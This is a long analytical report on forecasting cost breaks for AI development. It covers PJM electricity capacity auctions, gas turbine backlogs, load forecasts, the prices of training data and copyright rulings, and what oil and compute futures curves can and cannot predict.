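Doubling the price of energy would add 2–8% to the rent of an AI chip. The elevenfold rise in the capacity price since 2024 adds about 1% to the lowest rent and less to higher ones. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy, quoted by the trade news site Utility Dive, expects the monthly capacity charge of a 10-megawatt industrial customer to rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. If that customer were running GB300s, the increase would be just under 2 cents per processor-hour.

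At $2.30 an hour, an owner whose processor sits idle for a month for lack of power loses about $1,550 after saving on electricity, as much as seven years of the extra capacity charge. Developers will therefore pay almost any realistic price for electricity rather than wait, so a power shortage first shows up as delays in opening data centres. This also explains how Epoch AI could rank electricity among the tightest limits on training runs in 2030 even though it is a small part of their cost.

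### How an auction fixes the price in advance

PJM Interconnection runs the largest American grid, which serves 66 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Each of its capacity auctions covers a *delivery year*, from June to May. To set the capacity requirement, PJM multiplies the year's forecast peak demand by a factor that allows for breakdowns and extreme weather. For 2028/29, a peak of 165,954 megawatts times 0.9401 gave a requirement of 156,013 megawatts. The factor is below one because PJM credits each plant with only the part of its capacity that PJM can count on in an emergency.

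Owners of power plants then offer their capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until supply meets a demand curve that PJM sets, and every accepted plant receives the price at that point. On the curve that Lahvis and colleagues show, the price is at its maximum when supply is 99% of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5%, and zero at 106%. Losing 3.9 gigawatts of supply, about the output of four large nuclear reactors, can therefore double the price.

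PJM normally holds its capacity auction three years ahead so that power plant owners have time to build if the price is high. Disputes over the rules delayed several auctions, and the one for the year beginning in June 2025 was not held until July 2024. On 30 July, PJM (2024) announced a price of $269.92 per megawatt-day for most of its area, up from $28.92 the year before. Customers would start paying the new price on 1 June 2025, so the date of the increase was known ten months ahead.

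PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices since then, including what they would have been without the cap that took effect in 2025. The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which recalculates each auction's results without data-centre demand.

| Delivery year | Result announced | Price, dollars per megawatt-day | Price without the cap | Data centres' share of the cost |
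|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | 28.92 | – | – |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | 269.92 | – | 64% |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | 329.17 | 388.57 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | 333.44 | 529.80 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | 325.00 | 554.72 | 38% |

The elevenfold rise exaggerates the change because the starting price was unusually low. Prices averaged about $85 over the seven delivery years to 2024/25, so the new level is nearly four times the old one. The change is also lasting, since the auctions have fixed prices up to May 2029 and the rules for the following year set a floor of $181.91, more than twice the old average. Few other cost series let an analyst confirm a break years before it ends.

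### The cap and the data centres

The cap came out of a political dispute. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, that the auctions were producing unfair prices. To settle the complaint, PJM agreed to keep the price between about $175 and $325 for two auctions. After the second auction, Utility Dive reported that the limits had expired and would not apply to 2028/29, but in April 2026 FERC extended them for two more years. A forecaster who had followed the rules in force at the start of 2026 and judged supply and demand perfectly would have predicted about $555 instead of $325. In Castle and colleagues' terms, the cap was an outside cause, and forecasters could not have predicted it from data on power plants.

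The cap also explains why the data centres' share of the cost seems to fall. It lowers the actual price more than the price calculated without data centres, which is lower anyway. Without a cap, the same method attributes 74% of the 2027/28 cost to data centres instead of 40%. Over the four latest auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost to them, according to BTW Media.

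Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute this account in *Full of Cold Air*. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own model of the grid. After spending six months reconstructing PJM's model, they blame the auction's design and PJM's modelling errors for most of the rise in bills, and they put the cost of the errors at $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The two explanations are largely compatible. By the monitor's figures, demand from data centres raised the amount of capacity bought in the auction for 2026/27 by 0.7% and its cost by 82%. The effect on cost could be that large only because the demand curve is steep and supply was already tight.

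### What forecasters expected before July 2024

The causes were public before the auction. The consultancy ESAI Power had listed PJM's higher reserve target, its changes to how much credit each type of plant received, plant retirements and demand from data centres. After the auction, another consultancy, CRA (2024), counted 6.6 gigawatts of retired plants and less than 0.9 gigawatts of new capacity, and reported that forecast peak demand had risen by 3.2 gigawatts.

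In the second quarter of 2024, at most four months before the result, Steve Piper's team at the data company S&P Global combined these causes into a forecast of $197.40. In an S&P Global article of 25 July, five days before the result, Piper said, "We're sticking our necks out for a sevenfold increase in this auction." The price rose more than ninefold, so the forecast was 27% too low, but a no-change forecast would have missed by a factor of nine. After the low price of February 2023, Wood Mackenzie's *PJM's 2024/25 Base Residual Auction results* had suggested that prices might be bottoming out, but its public summary gave no date or price.

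Analysts did worse in the next auction, even though they had just seen the jump.

| Who and when | Forecast | Result | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, early 2023 | Prices may be bottoming out | Low was $28.92 | Yes, but with no date or price |
| Piper's team, second quarter of 2024 | $197.40 for 2025/26 | $269.92 | Yes, but too low |
| Aurora Energy Research, 2024 | About $250 for 2026/27, range $100–696 | $329.17 | No for the midpoint |
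| Pexapark, July 2025 | About $280 for 2026/27 | $329.17 | Yes, but too low |
| Mizuho, July 2025 | Anywhere between floor and cap for 2026/27, perhaps at the floor | At the cap | No |
| Tanya Peevey of S&P Global (2025), July 2025 | At the cap for 2026/27 | At the cap | Yes |

PJM sets the date of each auction in advance, although the one for 2026/27 was delayed from December 2024 to July 2025. These forecasters can therefore earn credit only for how well they predicted the price. Aurora's forecast range included almost any outcome. Buyers had ten months between the result and the first bill to adjust their budgets, but they could not use that time to get a cheaper contract because sellers had seen the result too.

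### Turbines and transformers

In the capacity cycle, a price this high should bring new plants once there has been time to build them. But the July 2026 PJM auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new generation and upgrades, and the total capacity secured fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement. One reason is that the price is still too low to pay for a new gas plant. Foley, of the energy research firm Enverus, estimates that one in PJM needs more than $400 per megawatt-day. The auction also guarantees its price for only one year.

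Another reason is the queue for equipment. GE Vernova is one of three companies that make most large gas turbines. In April 2025 its new orders were for delivery in 2028 (Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers*). In December the backlog reached into 2029, and the chief executive, Scott Strazik, predicted that the company would be sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026 (Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*). By the summer of 2026 new orders were for delivery in 2031 (Jaffe 2026), so the delivery date had moved back more than two months for each month that passed.

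GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract in mid-2026. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that the company plans to produce at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output grows evenly between those years, the company will have delivered about 113 gigawatts by the end of 2030, so the last of these customers would get their turbines in early 2031.

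But 63 of the 116 gigawatts are queue reservations that customers have not yet turned into firm orders. If customers dropped half of these reservations, GE Vernova would clear its backlog about a year sooner. If they dropped all of them, it would finish in late 2028. As with lithium and silicon, buyers who fear a shortage may have reserved more than they need. The backlog could also take longer to clear, because GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need nearly ten years.

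The other two large gas turbine makers are no quicker to add capacity. Mitsubishi Power's order books are full through 2030, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), and Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 gigawatts. Lahvis and colleagues report that all three are wary of expanding too fast because they overinvested in past booms.

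Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027, 195% above 2019 (Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*). That is about $1,250 for each GB300, far less than the processor's price, so AI developers can outbid utilities for a place in the queue. Wood Mackenzie also expected orders to peak in 2026. The queue would keep growing after that peak until new orders fell below output, and in the second quarter GE Vernova signed deals for about four times as much capacity as it plans to build in a quarter.

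Transformers, which change the voltage between power plants, the grid and the data centre, have a shorter queue than gas turbines. In mid-2025 the same consultancy put the average wait for a large transformer in the United States at about two and a half years, and nearly three for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The wait for a turbine therefore determines how soon a new gas plant can start running, but the wait for a transformer can still delay a data centre that relies on existing plants.

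Permits and grid studies add to these waits. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to a connection agreement, although PJM has since reformed the process. A data centre takes only two to three years to build. Gas plants ordered now are therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage before 2031. However, plants with earlier places in the queue will open from 2028, and demand could be lower than PJM expects.

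### The record of load forecasts

Forecasters have badly overestimated the electricity use of computers before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory soon found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. By 2010, data centres used about 2%. Total American demand hardly grew between 2007 and 2020, as more efficient lighting, appliances and factories offset the growth in population and output. Demand did not revive even when gas prices fell after 2008 and made electricity cheaper to produce.

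PJM has also raised a false alarm, warning in 2010 that New Jersey risked blackouts within two or three years. In response, the state passed a law requiring its utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 megawatts of new plants, but the courts later struck the law down. Lahvis and colleagues explain that PJM's forecast had not fully allowed for the recession. Once PJM lowered the forecast, new transmission lines were enough to remove the risk.

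Forecasts of growth in American electricity demand have risen since 2023. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the growth in peak demand that utilities and grid operators expect over the next five years. The total was 23 gigawatts in 2022, 38 in 2023, 128 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. The grid operator PJM forecast in 2026 that the summer peak in its area would rise from 156 gigawatts that year to 183 in 2030. PJM attributed about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth it expected between 2024 and 2030 to data centres.

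Current forecasts are based on better measurements than those of 1999. Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were using at the time. The Berkeley laboratory has since counted the servers and found that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of American consumption, up from 76 in 2018. The forecasts are weaker on when new demand will arrive. PJM relies on utilities to report large new customers. According to Lahvis and colleagues, new load in the summer of 2025 was 14% above forecast in northern Illinois and 12% above it in the Virginia zone, but 12% below it in one New Jersey zone. In three other zones, none of the load that utilities had forecast arrived.

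PJM now counts a large customer as firm only if it has put up money and signed an agreement for service, construction or supply. It has also commissioned an independent forecast.

### Forecasts for 2030

National forecasts published in 2024 and 2025 differ by a factor of two or more.

| Forecaster and date | American data centres' use, terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), May 2024 | 196–404 in 2030 |
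| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | 325–580 in 2028 |
| International Energy Agency, April 2025 | About 420 in 2030 |

Berkeley's lowest forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2028 is above three of EPRI's four scenarios for 2030. Part of the gap comes from their starting points, since EPRI put use in 2023 at 152 terawatt-hours and Berkeley put it at 176. Methods also differ. Berkeley worked from shipments of servers and AI chips, while utilities add up connection requests, which can count the same data centre more than once because a developer may apply to several utilities. In 2025 Grid Strategies judged utilities' forecasts for data centres to be about 25 gigawatts too high. Forecasts also depend on how heavily the equipment is assumed to run. A gigawatt of equipment consumes 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full power, but 6.2 at the 71% that Epoch AI assumes.

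The twofold range in EPRI's scenarios makes it very uncertain when data centres' electricity demand will reach any given level. Their use grew by about 18% a year between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, by the formula for limits given earlier, a twofold difference in demand shifts the date by more than four years.

The shortage in PJM is small by comparison. PJM would have met its requirement for 2028/29 if its forecast of peak demand had been 4.4% lower, and it expects the peak to grow by 3.6% in the following year. At that rate, the shortage would disappear if the new load arrived about fifteen months later than PJM expects. Late deliveries of chips or transformers alone could cause such a delay.

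A buyer can still predict a good deal about the next few prices. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) sets a price cap of $337.83 for the auction planned for December 2026 and a capacity requirement 1.7% higher than in the last auction. Because so few new plants are on offer, a price at the cap is by far the most likely result. PJM also planned to buy extra capacity, but postponed the purchase in September after FERC approved only part of the plan (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*).

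The first auction without the cap is due in May 2027, for power from June 2030. If PJM's load forecast and the rules stay as they are, the price could rise well above $500. If PJM cuts the forecast, as it did after 2010, a reduction of a few per cent could halve the price because the demand curve is steep.

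## The price of training data

Electricity buyers can look up the price of capacity years ahead, but nobody publishes a regular price for training data. Buyers and sellers negotiate most deals in private. Forecasters have therefore tried to predict things that are easier to measure, such as when public text will run out and how quickly websites will block the programs that collect it.

### Three sources and what they cost

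Developers get their data from the public web, licensed archives and paid workers. The web text often comes through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that anyone can download for free. The workers, increasingly specialists, write examples, grade a model's answers or build practice tasks that a program can mark.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected 78 deals from announcements, company filings and press reports. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, asked 18 people in the business what practice tasks cost. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate that recruiters advertised in October.

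| What the developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Public web text | Free, apart from collecting and filtering it |
| One HarperCollins book | $5,000, half of it for the author |
| One minute of video | $1–4 |
| News Corp's articles, for OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit's posts, for Google | About $60 million a year |
| One hour of a lawyer's time | $400 |
| One practice task | Usually $200–2,000 |
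| One replica of a website to practise on | About $20,000; up to $300,000 for a complex product |

HarperCollins's price works out at $40,000 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read) for a 100,000-word book, which is about 125,000 tokens. At that rate, the roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text would cost $12 trillion. Developers can license good material to supplement free web text, but none could afford to license enough to replace it.

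Licensing has grown since News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024. Digiday reports that People Inc. agreed in late 2025 to let Microsoft pay for each use of its articles, after selling OpenAI unlimited use for a lump sum, and that Meta signed with seven publishers that December. Everything-PR (2026), a trade site, lists more than 40 publisher deals as of 26 November 2026, including one in which Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year.

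Spending on human-made data has grown faster. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Companies that build foundation models accounted for 91% of it. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information, as reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

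### A price series that does not exist

These figures are not enough to form a price history. Everything-PR warns that both parties have confirmed only a minority of the deals it lists. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) counts more than 90 deals, but only paying clients can see the analysis. Estimates of the total market are also inconsistent. Quartz (2026) cites one firm that valued the whole market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued licensing, only part of that market, at $4.8 billion.

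Even a single large buyer's spending is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in the following year on the software in which models practise tasks. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimated Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast three- to fivefold growth into 2026.

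Even two licences from the same publisher are hard to compare. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI, partly as credit for OpenAI's software, and up to the same amount from Meta, so the similar figures don't show that the price has held steady. Barber and Denain were told that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a set of tasks, so prices could appear to rise just because more buyers insist on exclusivity.

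A change in the kind of work can also make the price of data appear to jump. In 2024 a research team led by Shayne Longpre paid people $25–30 an hour to label websites, which it considered well above the industry's usual rate. If an average hourly rate covered those labellers at first and lawyers at $400 an hour later, it would rise sharply even if nobody had received a raise. Without a fixed unit and regular price records, an analyst cannot establish when a trend actually broke and so cannot check the timing of a forecast.

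### The forecast that text would run out

The best-known forecast about data concerns its quantity. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much good text existed and how fast developers were using it, to find when use would reach the available supply. This is the limit-crossing calculation described earlier, with a limit that grows slowly.

To estimate the stock, Villalobos and colleagues looked at what developers were training on. Three well-known datasets were about half filtered web pages and other user-generated text, and the rest was mainly books, scientific papers, code and news. The team estimated how much text there was in digitised books, papers and public code, assumed that these sources would make up 30–50% of any good dataset, and scaled up to get the total. This gave 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing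 by 4–5% a year.

They estimated use in two ways. One extended the past trend, in which the size of the largest dataset had doubled every 15.8 months to reach 2 trillion words. The other started from the computing that developers would be able to afford. Their shorter account, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives median dates of mid-2024 for the trend and early 2024 for the computing method, with 90% ranges that together run from early 2023 to late 2025. Putting the trend's central figures directly into the limit formula gives the end of 2025, so the way of combining the inputs alone moved the date by more than a year.

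The same group revised the forecast in June 2024 in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They put the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, up from about 10 trillion, and the median date at 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. They gave two reasons for the larger stock. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Researchers had also found that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

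At the 2022 growth rate, a stock 30 times as large would have lasted six and a half years longer. The projected date for running out moved by only about four years because developers were also using text faster. Jones (2024) reports in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* that datasets were more than doubling every year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the larger stock. Datasets would need to double about 4.3 times to use all of it, which at one doubling a year would happen in 2028.

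Llama 3 also shows that the 2022 forecast of data use was accurate. The model came out in April 2024, almost exactly when use was forecast to exceed the estimated stock of high-quality text, and its dataset was larger than that whole stock. No shortage followed because the estimate of the stock was too low. The estimate counted only the kind of text that developers preferred in 2022, and their preferences later changed.

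The new limit has some of the same weakness. The stock could be from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and if token use doubles every year, that range alone spreads the date when text runs out over 3.3 years. The date also depends on how developers trade training efficiency against running costs. They often train a smaller model on more text than would be best for a given amount of computing, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter as the standard recipe, the text runs out in 2027. At a hundred times, it would have run out in 2025.

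In June 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, still called the limit "a serious bottleneck", according to Fortune (2024), but the group expected developers to find ways around it. In 2022 its members had estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040. That estimate came from a poll of the team rather than from the model. It is the forecast that matters most to a buyer, and it did not depend on the 2024 date.

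### What developers did instead

By 2026 the largest training runs had not grown as quickly as the forecast assumed. The standard recipe uses 20 tokens for each of the model's *N* parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With *D* tokens, the computing is *C* = 6*ND* and *N* = *D*/20, so

*D* = √(20*C*/6).

By this formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. A run would need about 5 × 10²⁸ operations to use all of it. If training runs grew fourfold a year from Anthropic's level, they would reach that size in mid-2031, three years after the median date but still within the forecast's range. Other developers may be closer to that size, and training on more text per parameter would make the date earlier.

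Developers have also come to rely on reinforcement learning, whose practice tasks stop being useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Developers then have to buy harder tasks, which probably take more expensive people longer to write. The cost of a useful task could therefore rise even if nobody's hourly rate did.

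Developers have a reason to pay high prices for reinforcement learning (RL) tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one training run spends $480 of computing on each task, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. Five runs spend $2,400, so a developer that saved a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task would waste far more than that on computing. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its argument depends on the $15 price. If a developer's own cost were a tenth of that, the computing for five runs would cost $240, and a $2,000 task would look expensive.

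Models can also write training text. OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. At Mechanize's $15 per million tokens, machine-made text costs about one 2,700th of HarperCollins's rate. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on its usefulness. It had worked in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer, but models trained repeatedly on their own output tended to become repetitive and produce text less like human writing. Where machine-made data does work, its price is mainly the price of computing, so its price trend would break when the trend in processor rents does.

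### Websites that shut out crawlers

Access to web text has changed much more abruptly than the amount of text. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies to trace these files and the terms of service of 14,000 sites back to 2016. It measured what share of three large training datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI company or web archive.

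| Share of text fully blocked by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Blocking of AI crawlers took off in mid-2023, probably because OpenAI and Google had just published the names of their crawlers, which site owners could then list in robots.txt. The underlying cause was publishers' anger at unpaid use of their work, which had been building for longer. A forecast that extended the nearly flat trend from before that summer would have missed the jump.

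Longpre and colleagues extrapolated the trend with a statistical model, which forecast that by April 2025 another 2–4% of all the text, and another 7–11% of the text from the largest sites, would be fully blocked. Checking this forecast would require repeating the audit on the same sites. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of a dataset of images and captions, found that site owners block AI crawlers far more often than ordinary search engines, but it doesn't give a comparable trend.

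The blocks barely change when text will run out. If use doubles every year, losing 6% of the stock brings that date forward by about a month. Terms of service restricted about 45% of the text in one of the datasets, though most crawlers ignore them. Losing that share of the stock would bring the date forward by ten months. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* points out that blocking also comes too late for pages that an archive has already copied.

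Blocks mostly reduce the quality of the text developers can use. They are concentrated on news sites, forums and social media, so a developer who respects them is left with older text and a larger share from company websites and online shops. The break in access in 2023–24 also affected some developers much more than others. Among the largest sites in one dataset, 25.9% of the text was closed to OpenAI, but only 9.8% to Google and 4.1% to Meta.

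### Known calendars and unknown rulings

Copyright lawsuits could suddenly change the price of data because they decide whether developers need a licence, and their court dates are public. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, although one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. The judge in Anthropic's case also ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated books the company had downloaded and kept, and he set a trial for December.

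The date of Anthropic's copyright trial was known, but the possible damages ranged over a factor of 200. American law allows damages from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 books in the eventual settlement, that is $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, three months before the trial, so a forecast that relied on the trial date would have been late. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

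The payment per title was four times the legal minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. It is less than HarperCollins's $5,000 a title, and it is a poor guide to licence prices because it covers past copying and gives no permission for future use. The total payment equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing at its late-2026 rate. The same judge had found that a developer may buy a printed book, scan it and train on it. If higher courts agree, a legal copy will cost roughly as much as a second-hand book and the scanning, so publishers will be able to charge little for anything already in print.

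The case against ROSS Intelligence took longer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued ROSS in 2020 for using Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival search tool. An appeals court agreed to hear the case in June 2025, so the industry knew a ruling was coming but not when. The court ruled against ROSS fifteen months later, on 29 September 2026. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), it distinguished the search tool from generative AI, which leaves the main question open. Even a forecaster who had predicted the loss and its date would have been wrong to expect a jump in licence prices.

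Few dated public forecasts give probabilities for these rulings, and many of the lawyers best placed to make such forecasts work for one of the parties. Settlements are the nearest substitute because they reflect what both sides privately expected from a trial, but they become public only when the uncertainty is over. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that several licensing deals have followed settled lawsuits, so the cases influence the market. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

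| Who and when | Forecast | Actual date | Direction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, November 2022 | Good text used up in 2024 | Datasets passed the estimated stock in April 2024, without a shortage | Yes on use, no on shortage |
| Villalobos and colleagues, November 2022 | 20% chance that lack of data slows training growth by 2040 | Open | Open |
| Longpre and colleagues, July 2024 | Another 7–11% of text from the largest sites blocked by April 2025 | Needs a repeat audit | Unscored |
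| Villalobos and colleagues, June 2024 | Public text used up in 2026–2032 | Open | Open |
| Mercor, July 2026 | Its gross margin rises from 33% to 46% in 2027 | Open | Open |

### Price, substitution or quality

If the cost trend for data breaks, developers will probably turn to substitutes before the break shows in prices, as they have each time so far. They filtered the web better and reused what they had when good text seemed about to run out, and old copies remained when sites blocked crawlers. Villalobos and colleagues add that a developer with no more text can keep enlarging its model, which gives gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before they level off. Larger models cost more to run, so a data shortage could show up as higher spending on processors.

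A loss of quality can add to a developer's costs later. A model trained on old text knows little about recent events, and its developer can make up for this by paying publishers for live access to their articles. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 2 deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. This spending is part of the cost of answering customers' questions, so an analyst who looks only at training budgets would miss it.

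The price of expert work seems most likely to rise, because a developer cannot copy a lawyer's judgement from an archive. Mercor pays its experts about two-thirds of its revenue. If an expert earns $100 an hour, the developer pays $149 at a 33% margin. At the 46% margin that Mercor expects in 2027, the developer would pay $185, or 24% more, with no change in the expert's pay. Mercor attributes the expected increase in margin to scale and a different mix of business, so prices may rise by less. Its customers can also do the work themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they increasingly do.

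The cost trend for training data may show no visible break. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues observed that leading developers spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not reversed: Mercor's annualized revenue in June 2026 was about a twentieth of what Anthropic alone spends on computing. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that the prices and terms now being agreed will be hard to change once they become normal, which would also keep the price series stable. But that gives publishers a reason to hold out for more now, and several have sued.

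Reddit disclosed data contracts worth a total of $203 million in the prospectus for its early 2024 stock market listing. The contracts have terms of two to three years, so the last of them should expire around the beginning of 2027. If Reddit publishes the value of the renewals, this will be one of the few cases where the same archive has been sold twice at known prices, although the new contracts may well cover more than the old ones.

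## Futures prices and early detection

Futures prices might contain better information about when a trend will break than forecasts from analysts and agencies, because traders lose money when they are wrong and analysts and agencies may not. If futures prices are no better, a buyer can still try to detect a break soon after it begins.

### What a forward curve contains

A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered later. The prices for a series of delivery dates form the *forward curve*. If oil costs $100 now and $95 for delivery in a year, the curve seems to forecast a 5% fall.

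Storage complicates this reading. A trader who borrows at 4% and pays 3% of the oil's value for a tank can buy a barrel today and deliver it in a year for about $107. If the future cost more than that, traders would buy oil, store it and sell futures until the gap closed. Even if everyone expected oil to reach $150, the future could not rise far above $107 until their buying had pushed up today's price. The future can fall well below today's price, though, because a refinery with oil in its tanks can keep running when deliveries fail. Economists call the value of that security the *convenience yield*. With *S* for today's price and *F* for the price of delivery in *T* years,

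*F* = *S*e^((*r* + *c* − *y*)*T*),

where *r* is the interest rate, *c* the storage cost and *y* the convenience yield, all as yearly rates. With *r* + *c* at 7% and *y* at 12%, the one-year future is $95.

Futures also contain a *risk premium*. Oil producers sell futures to guarantee their income, and speculators who buy them want to be paid for taking the risk. If everyone expects oil to stay at $100 and speculators want a 5% return, the future again trades at about $95. The curve alone cannot show whether $95 reflects an expected fall in price, scarce oil stocks or the risk premium.

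### Oil futures against the no-change forecast

The usual test of a forecast divides its average squared error by that of the no-change forecast, which assumes the price will stay where it is. A ratio below 1 means the forecast did better. In *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (2010), Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian found that oil futures tended to predict prices less accurately than the no-change forecast. They traced this to swings in the gap between futures and spot prices, which the convenience yield (the benefit of holding physical oil) can explain. In *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (2013), they and Robert Vigfusson found that futures did not reliably improve on the no-change forecast at horizons of up to a year.

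Christiane Baumeister and Kilian had more success with statistical models that use data such as oil production, oil inventories and world economic activity. They tested the models using only the data available at the time of each forecast.

| Forecast | Horizon | Squared error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|
| Oil futures | Up to 1 year | Roughly 1, often above it |
| Best model in Baumeister and Kilian (2012) | 1 month | 0.75 |
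| Best model in Baumeister and Kilian (2012) | 3 months | 0.76 |
| Best combination of models in Baumeister and Kilian (2015) | Up to 18 months | 0.88 |

A ratio of 0.75 means the typical error was about 13% smaller, and 0.88 means 6% smaller. These are the best results among several models, so a forecaster who had to choose a model beforehand would probably have gained less. The combination also predicted the direction correctly up to 72% of the time. EIA's short-term oil forecasts tended to be less accurate than assuming no change. The models' advantage is clearest over a few months, which helps with timing a purchase but not with planning a data centre.

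The futures curve gave no useful warning of the big falls in the oil price in 2008 and 2014. In early July 2008 American crude cost more than $140 a barrel, and oil for delivery a year or more later cost about as much. By late December the price was below $40. In June 2014 the curve sloped down only gently. The curve for Brent, the main international grade, had also sloped down for most of the previous three years while the price stayed near $110, so treating the slope as a warning would have produced false alarms for most of that time.

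The futures curve did better when oil prices bottomed out. In early 2009, with oil near $40 a barrel, futures for delivery at the end of that year traded above $50, and the price was about $75 by then. The rise was easier to forecast because storage tanks were filling up and the price was far below its recent level.

Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *Understanding the Decline in the Price of Oil since June 2014*, argue that more than half of the 44% fall in oil prices in the second half of 2014 was predictable in June from public data. If so, a model could have predicted much of a break that futures prices did not predict. But Baumeister and Kilian ran their model after the fall, when they knew which episode to explain.

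### The planned futures on computing time

CME Group (2026), which runs several American futures exchanges, announced in August that it would launch futures on rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and B200 processors on 5 October. Under CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers one processor for 730 hours, or one month, and settles in cash against an index of rents from Silicon Data. CME planned to list 36 consecutive monthly contracts, so trading would produce a three-year forward curve.

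Silicon Data reportedly also offers its own 36-month forward curve. Unless the curve is based on actual trades, it is closer to an analyst's forecast than to a market price, because nobody has to buy or sell at the prices it shows.

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s by the month and buys 1,000 contracts for June 2027 at $3.00 an hour. If the index settles at $4.00, the developer receives $730,000, enough to cover a rise of a dollar an hour in its own rent. If its rent has risen to $4.50, it is still $365,000 short. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that the indexes track on-demand prices, so a hedge may not match the costs of a customer who uses a different kind of capacity. Most spending is on long contracts, whose rents can rise while advertised prices stay flat, as happened in early 2026.

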